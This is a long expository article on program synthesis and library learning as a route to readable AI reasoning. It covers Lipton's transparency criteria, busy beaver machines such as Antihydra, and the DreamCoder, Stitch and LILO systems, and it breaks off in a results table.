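# Program synthesis and program search as a route to transparent general reasoning

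## Program synthesis and the claim that programs make reasoning readable

In program synthesis, a person specifies what a program should do, and a machine automatically searches for code that does it. This can save programmers time, but some researchers also hope that a system that reasons by finding programs could be both general and readable, because its conclusions would be code that a person can inspect, test and change. A large neural network, by contrast, computes its answer with billions of numerical weights, which no one can simply read as a description of a method.

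Program synthesis can fail to make reasoning readable either because the machine doesn't find a good program or because a person can't understand the program it finds.

### Specification, language and search

Every synthesis problem has a specification, a language and a search method. The specification defines what counts as a correct program. It may be a logical condition (for example, the output must contain the same numbers as the input, in ascending order) or a few input-output examples. When the specification is a set of examples and the program must generalise beyond them, researchers call the task program induction.

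The language determines which programs are possible. Most systems use a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language whose built-in functions suit one kind of problem, such as editing lists or transforming coloured grids. The search starts from these functions, called primitives, and the search method determines the order in which the machine tries combinations of them.

Take a language for lists of numbers. Among its primitives are `reverse`, which turns a list back to front, and `sort`, which puts a list in ascending order. The specification consists of two examples:

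- [1, 2, 3] → [3, 2, 1]
- [2, 5, 9] → [9, 5, 2]

Two examples map [1, 2, 3] to [3, 2, 1] and [2, 5, 9] to [9, 5, 2]. The programs `reverse(x)` and `reverse(sort(x))`, which puts any list in descending order, both fit because the example inputs are already in ascending order. On [4, 1, 6], however, `reverse(x)` returns [6, 1, 4] and `reverse(sort(x))` returns [6, 4, 1]. A lookup table that stores the two examples and returns an empty list for every other input also fits.

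The usual way to choose is to prefer the program with the smallest description length, which here means the fewest function calls. In 2020 Ellis, Wong and colleagues, in *DreamCoder*, their account of a system that learns to solve problems by writing programs, put this preference in terms of probability:

P(program | examples) ∝ P(examples | program) × P(program | language)

With input-output examples, the first factor on the right is 1 if the program reproduces every example and 0 if it does not. Programs that fit therefore differ only in the second factor, which is higher for shorter programs. Suppose the language has 160 primitives, each equally probable at every position, and ignore the choice of where to stop. A program of one call then has a prior probability of 1/160, and a program of two calls has 1/25,600. So `reverse(x)` is 160 times as probable as `reverse(sort(x))`. The lookup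 table is far less probable because it has to list all twelve numbers in the examples.

This is a bet, and one more example can overturn it. If the specification also contained [4, 1, 6] → [6, 4, 1], `reverse(x)` would no longer fit, however short it is. The bet also depends on the language. In a DSL with a built-in `sort_descending` and no `reverse`, the descending sort would be the one-call program, and reversal would need a longer program built from more basic parts. A program is simplest only relative to a language, so whoever chose the primitives has already taken a view on which answers are likely. Ellis and colleagues describe a carefully engineered DSL as a strong, hand-tuned bias on what the system learns.

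### Why the search is hard

The simplest search tries every one-call program, then every two-call program, and so on. Suppose each program is a chain in which every function takes the output of the one before, and the machine can test a million programs a second. With 160 primitives, the calculation is as follows.

| Calls in the chain | Number of programs | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25,600 | 0.03 seconds |
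| 4 | 6.6 × 10^8 | 11 minutes |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10^13 | 194 days |
| 8 | 4.3 × 10^17 | 13,600 years |

Doubling the length squares the number of programs. A computer a thousand times faster extends the search by less than one and a half calls, so faster hardware does not solve the problem. Eight calls is also very short for working software, and real programs branch and take several arguments, which makes the count grow even faster.

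As a rule of thumb, Ellis and colleagues put the difficulty of the search at breadth raised to the power of depth, where depth is the size of the program and breadth is the number of functions that are plausible at each choice. One way to shorten the search is to add useful functions to the language so that solutions need fewer calls. If forty extra functions cut an eight-call solution to four calls, there are 200^4, or 1.6 × 10^9, programs to search, which takes 27 minutes. Another way is to train a neural network to predict which functions are likely to help with the task. If the network narrows 160 options to ten at each step, eight calls give 10^8 programs, which take 100 seconds to search.

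Both figures assume that the added functions are the right ones and that the network does not discard a function the solution needs. When both conditions hold, search can be far faster. Ellis and colleagues report that their system found a program for sorting lists in under ten minutes. The program takes five calls in the language the system built for itself. The same program takes 32 calls in the starting primitives, and they estimate that brute-force search would need more than 10^72 years to find it.

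Their explanation of why program induction had so little impact on AI by 2020 follows from the same arithmetic. Practical systems needed a hand-designed DSL and usually a hand-designed search algorithm to exploit it, so each success was limited to its own domain.

### The case for programs

Ellis and colleagues argue that programs tend to extrapolate where purely statistical methods interpolate, so a few examples are often enough to determine a function. They also argue that programs are universal, since a general programming language can in principle express the solution to any problem a computer can solve. Finally, they argue that programs are interpretable by design. Scientists and engineers already write their models in mathematical and computational notation, and a person can reuse part of one program in another.

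In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), Case and Danger describe AlexNot, a system with no neural network that searches for the programs that best compress its data. They tested it on the ARC puzzles, grid tasks in which the solver must infer a hidden rule from a few before-and-after pairs. They call its reasoning "100% human-readable". They present the system as a proof of concept for combining symbolic and neural methods, and do not want the field to return to purely symbolic ones.

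In the list example, someone who receives `reverse(sort(x))` can run it on an empty list, a list with repeated numbers, or a list of ten thousand entries. If the program was only meant to reverse the list, deleting `sort` fixes it and leaves the rest unchanged. If descending order is needed often, they can name the whole expression and reuse it in other programs. They can also test a neural network on new lists, but it has no part labelled `sort` to delete, and correcting it usually means more training, with no guarantee that its other behaviour stays the same.

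An answer can be run, tested and edited because it is code, but being code does not make it generalise. The lookup table is also a program, and it does not generalise at all. A preference for short programs in a well-chosen language favours `reverse(x)` over the table, so the generalisation is partly due to the people who chose the language. Readability is even less assured, because a search that rewards fit and brevity may return a program that is short and correct but cryptic.

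### What "transparent" can mean

To test whether programs make reasoning readable, we first have to separate the different meanings of "readable". In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers kept calling their models interpretable without saying what they meant, and he distinguished three kinds of transparency.

A model as a whole is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation that leads to the output in reasonable time. Lipton noted that this can mean either that the model is small or that computing an output takes few steps. The two can differ in a decision tree, which may have thousands of nodes even though any one prediction follows a single short path from the root to a leaf.

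A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an explanation that makes sense by itself, as when a node in a medical decision tree corresponds to "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". This rules out models whose inputs are anonymous or heavily processed. Lipton also warned against trusting such explanations too readily, because the weight a linear model gives to vaccination when it predicts flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes age and immune deficiency.

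Algorithmic transparency concerns the procedure that produced the model. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model converges to a unique solution, but Lipton wrote that nobody could guarantee in advance that training a deep network would work on a new problem.

He argued that rule lists and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, and that a sufficiently unwieldy one may be less transparent than a compact neural network. The same applies to programs, so symbolic form alone does not make them readable. A DSL helps with decomposability as long as its primitives have clear meanings, as `reverse` does. But when a machine adds a function to the language under a name like `f17`, the reader must first work out what it does. The five-call sorting program is easy to read only for someone who understands the functions it calls.

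Lipton's terms are still in use, though their meanings have shifted somewhat. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey, nests the three, so a simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) redefines algorithmic transparency as openness of the mathematical process from input to output. Any program with available source code would meet that definition. Lipton's definition is more useful for program synthesis because it distinguishes the program from the process that found it.

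The claim that a system's reasoning is readable may refer to the finished program, the search that found it, or the neural network that guided the search.

Simulatability and decomposability are the relevant criteria for the finished program. Here programs have an advantage over what Lipton calls post-hoc explanations, such as a verbal justification added after a prediction. Such an explanation can be informative without describing how the model works. The synthesised program itself computes the answer, so a reader who follows it follows the computation.

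As a search method, exhaustive enumeration by length has high algorithmic transparency. If it returns a program, no shorter program in the language fits the examples, and anyone can know this without watching the search run. This guarantee also explains why the search chose `reverse(x)` over the descending sort. It is harder to explain why a search chose a program if it stops at a time limit or randomly alters promising programs.

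The network that guides a program search is as opaque as any other network, but its role limits the harm it can do. In DreamCoder, the network ranks candidate programs, the search tries them roughly in that order until time runs out, and a separate check runs each candidate on the examples. A bad ranking cannot make a wrong program pass the check, but it can keep the search from reaching a better one. Suppose `reverse(sort(x))` and `reverse(x)` both fit the examples, but the network ranks the first near the top and the second too low to be tried within the time limit. The system would return the descending sort, and a reader could not tell from the code why it favoured that hypothesis over the other. This may not matter much to someone who only wants to use the program, but it matters to someone who wants to understand the system's choice.

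### Short programs that defy their readers

Lipton's decision tree takes a lot of storage but runs quickly. A program with loops can be very short yet require an immense amount of computation, and the extreme cases come from the busy beaver problem.

A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer. It has an endless tape of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, and a head that reads one cell at a time. It also has a fixed number of states and a table with one rule for each combination of state and symbol. Each rule specifies the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. The busy beaver value S(n), which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, is the largest number of steps that an n-state machine can take from an all-zero tape before it halts. Machines that run forever do not count, so finding S(n) requires determining which machines never halt.

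A 5-state machine has a table of only ten entries. The 5-state champion has been on record since September 1989, according to *BB(6)*, a page the research community keeps on BusyBeaverWiki, but it was not proved to be the champion until 2024. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) gives the result as S(5) = 47,176,870. The proof enumerates 181,385,789 machines and decides whether each one halts, and Coq, a program that checks formal proofs step by step, verified it. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* for July 2026 records that the community finished translating the proof into Lean, another such checker, that month, and that a contributor had produced most of the translation with the AI model Claude. A modern computer can easily run the champion for 47 million steps. The 35 years were spent on working out whether the other machines halt, which nobody could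 tell even though anyone could read their tables in full.

The question is open for machines with six states, and one obstacle is a machine called Antihydra, which researchers singled out in June 2024. Its complete program follows. Each entry gives the symbol to write, the direction the head moves and the next state.

| State | If the cell holds 0 | If the cell holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, right, to B | write 1, right, stay in A |
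| B | write 0, left, to C | write 1, left, to E |
| C | write 1, left, to D | write 1, left, stay in C |
| D | write 1, left, to A | write 0, left, to B |
| E | write 1, left, to F | write 1, right, stay in E |
| F | halt | write 0, right, to A |

A person can follow any single step, and that tells them almost nothing. Brubaker, in *why busy beaver hunters fear the antihydra*, compares a description at this level to explaining a pocket calculator by its transistors. Researchers did find a better description. As BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* shows, the table carries out a simple piece of arithmetic, and a few lines of Python can express it:

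```
n, score = 8, 0
while score >= 0:
    score += 2 if n % 2 == 0 else -1
    n = 3 * n // 2
```

A program can be easy to read even when nobody knows whether it will ever stop. One example starts with 8 and repeatedly multiplies the number by one and a half, rounding down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90 and so on. It stops if the odd numbers ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. Every line has a plain meaning, and a schoolchild could carry out the first twenty rounds on paper.

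There is good reason to expect that Antihydra never halts. If odd and even numbers turned up like heads and tails, the score would gain half a point per round on average. After 2^38 rounds, about 275 billion, the score is above 137 billion. If the score followed a random walk, the chance of it falling from there to below zero would be less than 10^(−28 billion). But each number is determined by the last, and a proof would have to rule out a long run of odd numbers later in the sequence. The difficulty is close to that of Mahler's Z-number problem, an old open question about multiples of the powers of 3/2. Google DeepMind lists Antihydra in a collection of formally stated open problems and notes that there is no consensus on whether it halts.

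Antihydra was still unsolved in late October 2026, and so was the 6-state problem as a whole. However, the number of undecided machines is falling fast. Counting equivalent machines once, a list maintained by the contributor mxdys shrank from 964 machines on 8 September to 797 on 30 September. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* for September 2026 credits much of that month's progress to AI solvers. By 30 October, BusyBeaverWiki listed 608. Machines that do halt can also run far too long to simulate. The 6-state record holder runs for more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.10 steps, where the double arrow stands for a tower of powers (10↑↑3 is 10 to the power of 10^10). Writing such numbers out in standard notation is physically impossible, according to Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025).

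The community calls machines like Antihydra "Cryptids". BusyBeaverWiki's *Cryptids* defines them as machines whose behaviour follows a relatively simple mathematical rule that belongs to a class of unsolved and presumably hard problems. The page describes this definition as somewhat subjective.

Finding such rules is becoming automatic. *At the Limits of Computability* (2026) describes a system built on Google's Gemini model that turns records of a machine's run into equations and proves in Lean that the equations match the machine. The Russian technology outlet iXBT reports in *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин* (2026) that the system produced proven rules for 11 six-state machines that had no documented analysis before. A reader can now have a compact, machine-checked account of what these programs do at every stage, but it is still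 unknown whether any of them halts, which is the question that prompted the work.

Antihydra does reasonably well by Lipton's criteria. Its text is small, its parts are clear, and a person or a computer can work out the result of any fixed number of rounds. But the reader can't answer a question about the whole run, namely whether the program will ever do a certain thing. People who inspect code for safety or correctness often ask questions of this form.

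Busy beaver researchers look for the worst cases, so their examples don't show that short programs are generally opaque. There is no reason to expect a program that solves a list puzzle to resemble them. A language designer can also exclude such cases by leaving out open-ended loops, so that any chain of `reverse`, `sort` and similar functions finishes on any finite list. But such a language can't express every computation, and the ability to do so was one of the attractions of programs.

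## DreamCoder and learning a library of reusable functions

DreamCoder automatically builds a library of functions for program search, a process researchers call library learning. Well-chosen functions can turn an impractically long search into a short one. Ellis and colleagues released the system in 2020 and published a more technical account in 2021. DreamCoder starts with a small language and a set of training problems, typically 100 to 200, from one domain. It then defines new functions in terms of the language's primitives or functions it learned earlier, and trains a neural network to predict which functions a given problem is likely to need.

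Some of the training problems must have very short solutions in the starting language, because DreamCoder has nothing to learn from until it solves one. The problems must also share ideas. Ellis and colleagues give the example of a set with easy list problems and hard graph problems, where the functions learned on the lists would not help with the graphs.

### Wake, abstraction and dreaming

DreamCoder runs in cycles of three phases. In the wake phase, it tries to solve a random batch of training problems with its current library. It tests programs in the order the network ranks them and keeps up to five that fit each problem, preferring those most probable under the current library.

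In the abstraction phase, DreamCoder looks for code that recurs across the solutions. It turns a recurring piece into a function if this makes the library and the solutions, taken together, simpler, and it repeats this until no new function helps. Larger functions in the next cycle can use functions from this one, so the library grows in layers.

The dreaming phase trains the network. A hundred or two hundred problems are too few for that, so only half of the training data consists of "replays", which are training problems that DreamCoder has already solved. The other half consists of "fantasies". To create one, DreamCoder assembles a random program from its library, runs it on inputs from the training problems and records the outputs. This gives a new problem that the program is certain to solve.

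Random programs are often clumsy, and a network trained to reproduce them would waste search time on expressions like `x + 0`. DreamCoder therefore searches for the most probable program that gives the same outputs and trains the network to predict that one. The network's predictions also depend on where a function would go, so it can rule out adding zero while still allowing zero elsewhere. Ellis and colleagues tested both changes in a toy language with only 0, 1 and addition. A simpler network, trained the conventional way, added zero in 37.4% of sampled programs, compared with 2.5% for DreamCoder's network. DreamCoder's network also put the brackets in the same place in 97.9% of sums such as 1 + 1 + 1, compared with 63.0% for the simpler one. Consistent bracketing matters because a search that tries every equivalent way of writing a sum spends most of its time on repeats.

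A better library produces more interesting fantasies, which train a better network. That network solves more problems in the next wake phase, and the solutions supply more code for the library.

### The objective

Ellis and colleagues describe the whole procedure as approximate Bayesian inference, with one quantity to maximise:

J(D, θ) = P(D, θ) × ∏ₓ Σᵨ P(x | ρ) × P(ρ | D, θ)

The symbols have the following meanings.

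- x is a training task, and the product ∏ₓ runs over all the tasks.
- ρ (rho) is a program, and the sum Σᵨ runs over all programs.
- D is the library, including the starting primitives.
- θ (theta) is a list of weights, which set how likely a program is to use each function in the library.
- P(D, θ) is the prior probability of the library and its weights. It falls as the definitions in the library get longer: P(D) is proportional to exp(−λ × the total size of the definitions), where λ is a number that the researchers choose.
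- P(x | ρ) is the probability of the task's data if ρ is the right program, which is again 1 or 0 for input-output examples.
- P(ρ | D, θ) is the probability of writing ρ with this library and these weights, which again favours short programs.

There are infinitely many programs, so DreamCoder sums only over those it has found and kept, at most five per task. The omitted terms can't be negative, so the result is a lower bound on J. The wake phase raises the bound by finding better programs while the library stays fixed. The abstraction phase changes D and θ while keeping the same solutions, though it may rewrite them in equivalent forms.

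The network, which Ellis and colleagues write as Q(ρ | x), approximates P(ρ | x, D, θ), the probability that ρ is the right program given the task and the library. It doesn't appear in J, and its only purpose is to guide the wake phase to programs that make J large.

Taking negative logarithms turns the products into sums and the probabilities into description lengths. *Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?* (2026), which applies the same principle to descriptions of everyday events, writes the simplified goal as follows:

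total length = length of the library + sum of the lengths of the programs, given the library

### A compression example

The simplified goal is easy to work through by hand. Suppose the language has `sort`, `reverse`, ordinary arithmetic, `first`, which returns the first item of a list, and `rest`, which returns everything after the first item. Suppose also that DreamCoder has solved three tasks, and that all three solutions contain `first(reverse(sort(...)))`. A program's size is its number of nodes, with one node for every function, variable or number. The table gives the sizes before and after the shared code becomes a function `f1`.

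| Task | Before | Nodes | After | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double the largest number | `multiply(2, first(reverse(sort(x))))` | 6 | `multiply(2, f1(x))` | 4 |
| Largest number after the first item | `first(reverse(sort(rest(x))))` | 5 | `f1(rest(x))` | 3 |
| Gap between largest and smallest | `subtract(first(reverse(sort(x))), first(sort(x)))` | 8 | `subtract(f1(x), first(sort(x)))` | 6 |
| Definition of `f1(a)` | none | 0 | `first(reverse(sort(a)))` | 4 |
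| Total | | 19 | | 17 |

Each use of `f1` saves two nodes and its definition adds four, so the function breaks even at two uses and reduces the total node count from the third. The shorter piece `reverse(sort(a))` also occurs three times, but naming it saves one node per use and adds three for the definition, so the total stays the same. Storing the three whole solutions as new functions would increase the total, because the definitions would take 19 nodes and the calls another six. A good function has to be large enough to save nodes at each use and general enough to have many uses.

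DreamCoder's real objective differs in the details. It multiplies the number of library nodes by λ, adds a penalty for each extra weight in θ, and scores a call by its probability.

### Shared structure that the text does not show

In the table, the shared piece appears word for word in all three programs. Often it doesn't. Ellis and colleagues illustrate this with two programs that DreamCoder found with very basic primitives, one to double every number in a list and one to subtract 1 from every number. In simpler notation, where `cons(a, l)` puts the item `a` at the front of the list `l`, they are:

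```
double(l) = if empty(l) then [] else cons(first(l) + first(l), double(rest(l)))
minus1(l) = if empty(l) then [] else cons(first(l) - 1, minus1(rest(l)))
```

A person sees at once that both programs go through a list and do something to each item. One computes `first(l) + first(l)` and the other computes `first(l) - 1`. A system that only looks for matching text can't cut out these expressions and pass them in as arguments, because they mention `l`, which has a new value at every step of the recursion.

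The way round this is to rewrite the programs without changing what they do. `first(l) + first(l)` is the same as taking the function "add a number to itself" and applying it to `first(l)`. Likewise, `first(l) - 1` is "subtract 1" applied to `first(l)`. Now both programs apply some function `f` to `first(l)`, and `f` doesn't mention `l`, so they share everything else:

```
map(f, l) = if empty(l) then [] else cons(f(first(l)), map(f, rest(l)))
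double(l) = map(z -> z + z, l)
minus1(l) = map(z -> z - 1, l)
```

This is how DreamCoder arrives at `map`, a standard functional programming tool. Running a program replaces a function's variables with the values it receives. Refactoring in DreamCoder reverses this by starting with a finished expression and finding functions and values that could have produced it. There are infinitely many possibilities, so Ellis and colleagues normally allow at most three of these reverse steps. Even with that limit, each of these two small programs has about 10^14 refactorings.

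DreamCoder stores alternative versions of a program in a graph where they share their common parts, much as a menu with ten starters and ten main courses describes a hundred meals in twenty lines. A graph with a million nodes, which takes minutes to compute, represents all 10^14 versions. The graph also combines separate small rewrites. If 1 + 1 can become `double(1)` and 5 + 5 can become `double(5)`, the graph already contains `double(1) * double(5)` as a version of (1 + 1) × (5 + 5), without a search for two-step rewrites. The computation required still grows exponentially with the number of steps.

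### How well it worked

Ellis and colleagues tested DreamCoder in eight domains.

| Domain | What defines a task | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| List processing | input-output examples | 218, half of them held out for testing |
| Text editing | input-output examples | 128 for training, 108 for testing |
| LOGO graphics | a picture to draw with a simulated pen | 160, half held out |
| Block towers | a tower to rebuild with a simulated hand | 107, half held out |
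| Text patterns | five strings of the same kind, such as prices | 256, half held out |
| Curve fitting | points on a curve | polynomials and ratios of polynomials |
| Physical laws | numbers that obey a law | 60 |
| Recursive functions | introductory programming exercises | 20 |

DreamCoder's text-editing result is the easiest to compare with other work because the 108 test problems came from a 2017 program synthesis competition. Ellis and colleagues report that, with ten minutes per problem, DreamCoder solved 3.7% of them before learning and 79.6% afterwards. The average search time fell from 235 seconds to 40. The best competitor, CVC4, solved 82.4% with an hour and eight processors per problem, and DreamCoder solved 84.3% with the same time and processors. DreamCoder used a single library that it had learned itself, whereas the competition supplied a different hand-made set of primitives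 for each problem. This is strong evidence that a learned library can replace a hand-made one, at least in a domain this narrow.

To find out which parts of the system mattered, the researchers tested one version that couldn't add functions to the library and another that had no network. On the drawing and tower tasks, neither ever solved more than 60% of the held-out problems, while the full system solved nearly all of them. The full system did at least as well as every alternative in each of the six domains with held-out tests. The alternatives included a version that stored whole solutions as new functions and a plain search that ran for 24 hours per task and tried up to 400 million programs.

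One text-pattern task illustrates what library learning and the network each contributed. Given five American phone numbers such as (715) 967-2697, the full system returned the pattern `(ddd) ddd-dddd`, where `d` is any digit. Without library learning it returned `.ddd) ddd.dddd`, where each dot is any character, so the pattern also generates "m627) 674,0602". Without the network it returned `.(d)*) (d)*dd.(d)*`, where `(d)*` is a run of digits of any length, so the pattern also generates "=2) 279-876273". All three patterns fit the examples, but a person would write only the first.

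Ellis and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.79 between library depth and tasks solved. The data points are successive training cycles, and both depth and success tend to rise during training, so the correlation is weaker evidence that the library helps than the ablations are.

The baselines include a neural network that writes programs directly, trained on samples from the starting language, but no network that predicts the answer without writing a program. The experiments therefore show that learning a library works better than not learning one, but they provide little evidence about whether programs work better than direct prediction.

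### Sixty laws and a year of computing

Two of the experiments gave DreamCoder very little to start with. In the first, the researchers took 60 physical laws and mathematical identities from revision sheets for American school and medical-entrance exams and generated numbers that obeyed each one. DreamCoder began with arithmetic and a few general functions on sequences. Ellis and colleagues report that after eight cycles it solved 93.3% of the 60 in the best of five runs and 84.3% on average. It first built the tools of vector algebra, such as inner products and lengths, and then a general inverse-square law, which it used for both Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of the force between electric charges.

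This result is easy to overstate. The researchers had already chosen which quantities to measure and sorted the data by law, so DreamCoder only had to find a formula for each set of numbers. They also expressed physical constants in Planck units, where the gravitational constant is 1, so DreamCoder didn't have to find its value. The 60 laws were the training set, so the score doesn't measure how well the library would work on new laws. EC2, an earlier system by some of the same researchers, used a simpler method of extracting functions and averaged 81.1%, so refactoring made only a small difference here.

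In the second experiment, refactoring mattered much more. DreamCoder started with a dozen basic operations from the 1959 version of the programming language Lisp, a bare mechanism for recursion, and 20 exercises of the kind found in a first programming course. It solved all 20 and, along the way, built `fold`, which works through a list and combines its items into one result, and `unfold`, which grows a list from a starting value. It then defined its other recursive functions, including `map`, in terms of those two. Computer scientists already knew that other recursive functions could be built from `fold` and `unfold`, but this knowledge was not built into DreamCoder. EC2 did not find either function. It built 14 functions, which were more specialised than DreamCoder's 11, and failed on the harder exercises.

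The run took about five days on 64 processors, or nearly a year of processor time, for 20 beginners' exercises. In the other domains, training usually took around a day on 20 to 100 processors. Ellis and colleagues concluded that learning so much from so few built-in functions is unlikely to be the best route to AI, and they recommend starting with a rich set.

### Stitch: a faster way to find functions

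Refactoring accounts for part of DreamCoder's heavy computation. *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (Bowers, Olausson and colleagues, 2022) presented Stitch, a replacement for the abstraction phase. Stitch builds the shared function directly, one symbol at a time, instead of rewriting the programs until something shared appears.

Their running example has three small programs, which contain these expressions:

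- 3 + (2 + 4) × 2
- 3 + 4 × (3 + x)
- 3 + x × (2 + 1)

Stitch starts with an empty pattern, a single hole that matches any piece of code. It fills the hole in every possible way, which might give `3 + ?`, and then repeats this with the new hole. Making a pattern more specific never adds places where it matches, so any function grown from `3 + ?` can save at most the total size of the code that `3 + ?` matches. If Stitch has already found a finished function that saves more than that, it drops the pattern and everything that could grow from it. In the example, it ends with `fn0(a, b) = 3 + a × b`, the function that shrinks the three programs most.

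This pruning makes the method practical. When Bowers and colleagues switched off all of Stitch's shortcuts, it failed to find a function in any of eight test collections within 90 minutes and 50 gigabytes of memory. With the shortcuts on, it took tens of milliseconds to find each function on problems from DreamCoder's own experiments. It was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than DreamCoder and used less than a hundredth of the memory, even though DreamCoder had eight processors and Stitch ran on a single thread. Stitch's libraries compressed the programs about as well as DreamCoder's, and often better.

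The gap was wider on the eight test collections, each made up of 250 programs for technical drawings or block towers. Programs averaged between 76 and 189 symbols, depending on the collection. DreamCoder couldn't extract any functions from any collection, even with hours of running time and 256 gigabytes of memory. Stitch took between a quarter of a second and 77 seconds on average and used less than one gigabyte. Its libraries also shrank programs it hadn't seen, by a factor of 2.55 for drawings of castles built from blocks and 11.57 for nuts and bolts.

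Bowers and colleagues measured the quality of a library by how much it compresses programs. They didn't test whether DreamCoder would solve more new problems if it used Stitch. Stitch also doesn't speed up the wake phase, in which DreamCoder still has to find the solutions.

Stitch is also limited because, to run fast, it looks only at the text of the programs. It finds nothing in common between 2 × 8 and 7 × 2, although both double a number, because it has no rule for swapping the two sides of a multiplication. *Numerical Superoptimization for Library Learning* (2026) still describes Stitch as guaranteed to pick the best function but unable to use equations between programs. Babble, a system that appeared at the same time as Stitch, can use them. It is 10 to 100 times faster than DreamCoder, which still makes it considerably slower than Stitch.

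DreamCoder's refactoring can be combined with Stitch's search. Bowers and colleagues tried to recover `fold`, `unfold`, `map`, `filter` and a function that merges two lists item by item. DreamCoder found all five only when they allowed it four steps of refactoring, which took more than two and a half days (228,048 seconds). A prototype that applied one step of refactoring and then used Stitch's search method found all five in 51 minutes.

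### What a reader gets from the library

Ellis and colleagues compare DreamCoder's library to the layers of a deep neural network, but each layer consists of code, which makes it "naturally interpretable and explainable by humans". Their example is a five-call program for sorting a list. DreamCoder first learned `filter`, which keeps the items that pass a test. It used `filter` to build a function that finds the largest item in a list, then used that function to build one that finds the nth largest. The sorting program finds the nth largest item for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. A person can follow these steps, though few programmers would sort a list this way.

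But the description is in English, and Ellis and colleagues supplied words like "largest". DreamCoder outputs only definitions. The functions below come from the Lisp experiment's library, in simpler notation and without the researchers' labels.

```
f1(x, g, h, p) = if p(x) then [] else cons(h(x), f1(g(x), g, h, p))
f2(f, x, y)    = f1(x, u -> f(u, 1), z -> z, u -> u = y)
f3(n)          = f2(+, 0, n)
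```

To understand `f3(4)` in a program, a reader has to trace the functions it calls. `f3(4)` calls `f2` with addition, 0 and 4. `f2` then calls `f1` with instructions to start at 0, add 1 at each step, put each value in the list unchanged and stop at 4. The result is [0, 1, 2, 3], so `f3(n)` lists the whole numbers from 0 to n − 1. Ellis and colleagues label `f3` `range` and `f2` `count_to`, and `f1` is `unfold`.

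The labels would have saved the reader from working through the definition, but they also hide a problem. `f3(-1)` counts up from 0 until it reaches −1, so it never stops, whereas Python's `range` returns an empty sequence in that case. Anyone who works through the definition can find this problem, which is an advantage over a neural network.

A library whose functions lack descriptive names can make a single program harder to read. In the compression example, the program for the gap between the largest and smallest numbers shrank from eight nodes to six, but a reader who doesn't know what `f1` does must also read its four-node definition, for a total of ten. Each of the other two programs also takes two more nodes to read than before. The library reduces the amount of reading only if someone reads all three programs, or if `f1` is given a name that explains what it does.

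Not every learned function has a purpose that a name could express. Compression favours large, frequent pieces of code, whether or not they are meaningful concepts. In the Stitch example, the best possible function is `3 + a × b`, which is clear as arithmetic but corresponds to no idea that anyone would want to name. The example is artificial, but similar things happen in practice. In the drawing domain, DreamCoder learned functions that draw polygons and semicircles, and one that repeats any drawing around a centre. It also learned two that Ellis and colleagues called "s-curve" and "arc", which they concede "may be less interpretable" although DreamCoder used them for many drawings.

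The evidence that people can understand these libraries comes from the researchers' own inspection. The 2021 evaluation tested whether the library and the network together solve more problems faster, whether the network changes the library, and whether refactoring is necessary. It didn't measure how long an outsider needs to work out what an unnamed function does or how often they get it wrong. LILO, a later system, uses a language model to name and describe the functions that Stitch finds.

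The strongest case for the library as a source of understanding is that it shows which functions different programs share. For example, the programs for Newton's and Coulomb's laws call the same inverse-square function, which reflects a real similarity in the physics. Sharing also means that fixing an error in `f1` fixes it in every program that uses it, though changing `f1` to suit one program may break the others.

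### What DreamCoder was given

People still chose much of what DreamCoder started with. Its language for list problems included the standard functions `map`, `fold` and `length`, but also `is-prime` and `is-square`. Its starting language for drawings and towers had built-in loops. The choice of primitives matters less for DreamCoder than for earlier systems because it can build what is missing, but the Lisp experiment shows how quickly the required computation grows when it starts with less.

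Each domain also had its own library, learned from its own small set of problems. Ellis and colleagues raise the possibility of one library for many domains but leave it to future work. The same algorithm worked in eight domains, but DreamCoder did not produce one general reasoner that covered them all.

Finally, DreamCoder was tested on clean inputs. For tasks with input-output examples, P(x | ρ) is 0 if a program gets even one example wrong, so a single typing error among fifteen examples rules out the correct program. DreamCoder would then either fail or return a longer program that treats the error as a special case. The text-pattern and curve-fitting tasks tolerate some irregularity because their programs assign probabilities to the data. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that much real-world data is far messier than the data they tried, and they expect that handling it will require heavier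 use of neural networks and probability. Some later systems have moved in that direction while keeping the growing library. In Eric Pang's solver for the ARC puzzles, for example, a language model writes the candidate programs.

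## Library learning with language models

DreamCoder took days of computing to learn a domain, and the functions it learned had no names. *LILO* (Grand, Wong and colleagues, 2023) used language models to address both problems. A language model proposes programs, Stitch compresses them into a library, and a language model then names and describes each new function.

### How LILO works

Each task in LILO comes with examples and a short English description. The prompt contains the current library, some solved tasks with their programs, and the new task's description. The language model proposes up to 16 programs, and LILO runs each one and keeps those that solve the task. LILO then runs a DreamCoder-style search, which can find programs that the language model missed.

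Next, Stitch looks for shared code in all the solutions found so far. This usually takes seconds, so LILO can rebuild its library from the starting language in every round and drop functions that seemed useful early on but no longer shorten the code. In the last step, AutoDoc, a language model documents each new function from examples of its use.

In the string-editing tasks, for example, many solutions contained the expression `(or 'a' (or 'e' (or 'i' (or 'o' 'u'))))`. Stitch made it a function, `fn_42`, and AutoDoc named it `vowel_regex`. This name can help in naming later functions, because `not vowel_regex` is easier to recognise as a consonant than `not fn_42`. A search with no knowledge of English would have to pick the vowels out of 26^5 (about 12 million) combinations of letters.

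The table gives the average share of test tasks solved over three runs. The DreamCoder results are from a later version that also uses the English descriptions and has Stitch as its compressor.

| System | String editing | Questions about scenes | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamCoder | 43.9% | 94.5% | 28.5% |
| Language model alone | 76.1% | 88.7% | 32.1% |
| Language model and search, no library learning | 76.6% | 96.4% | 37.8% |
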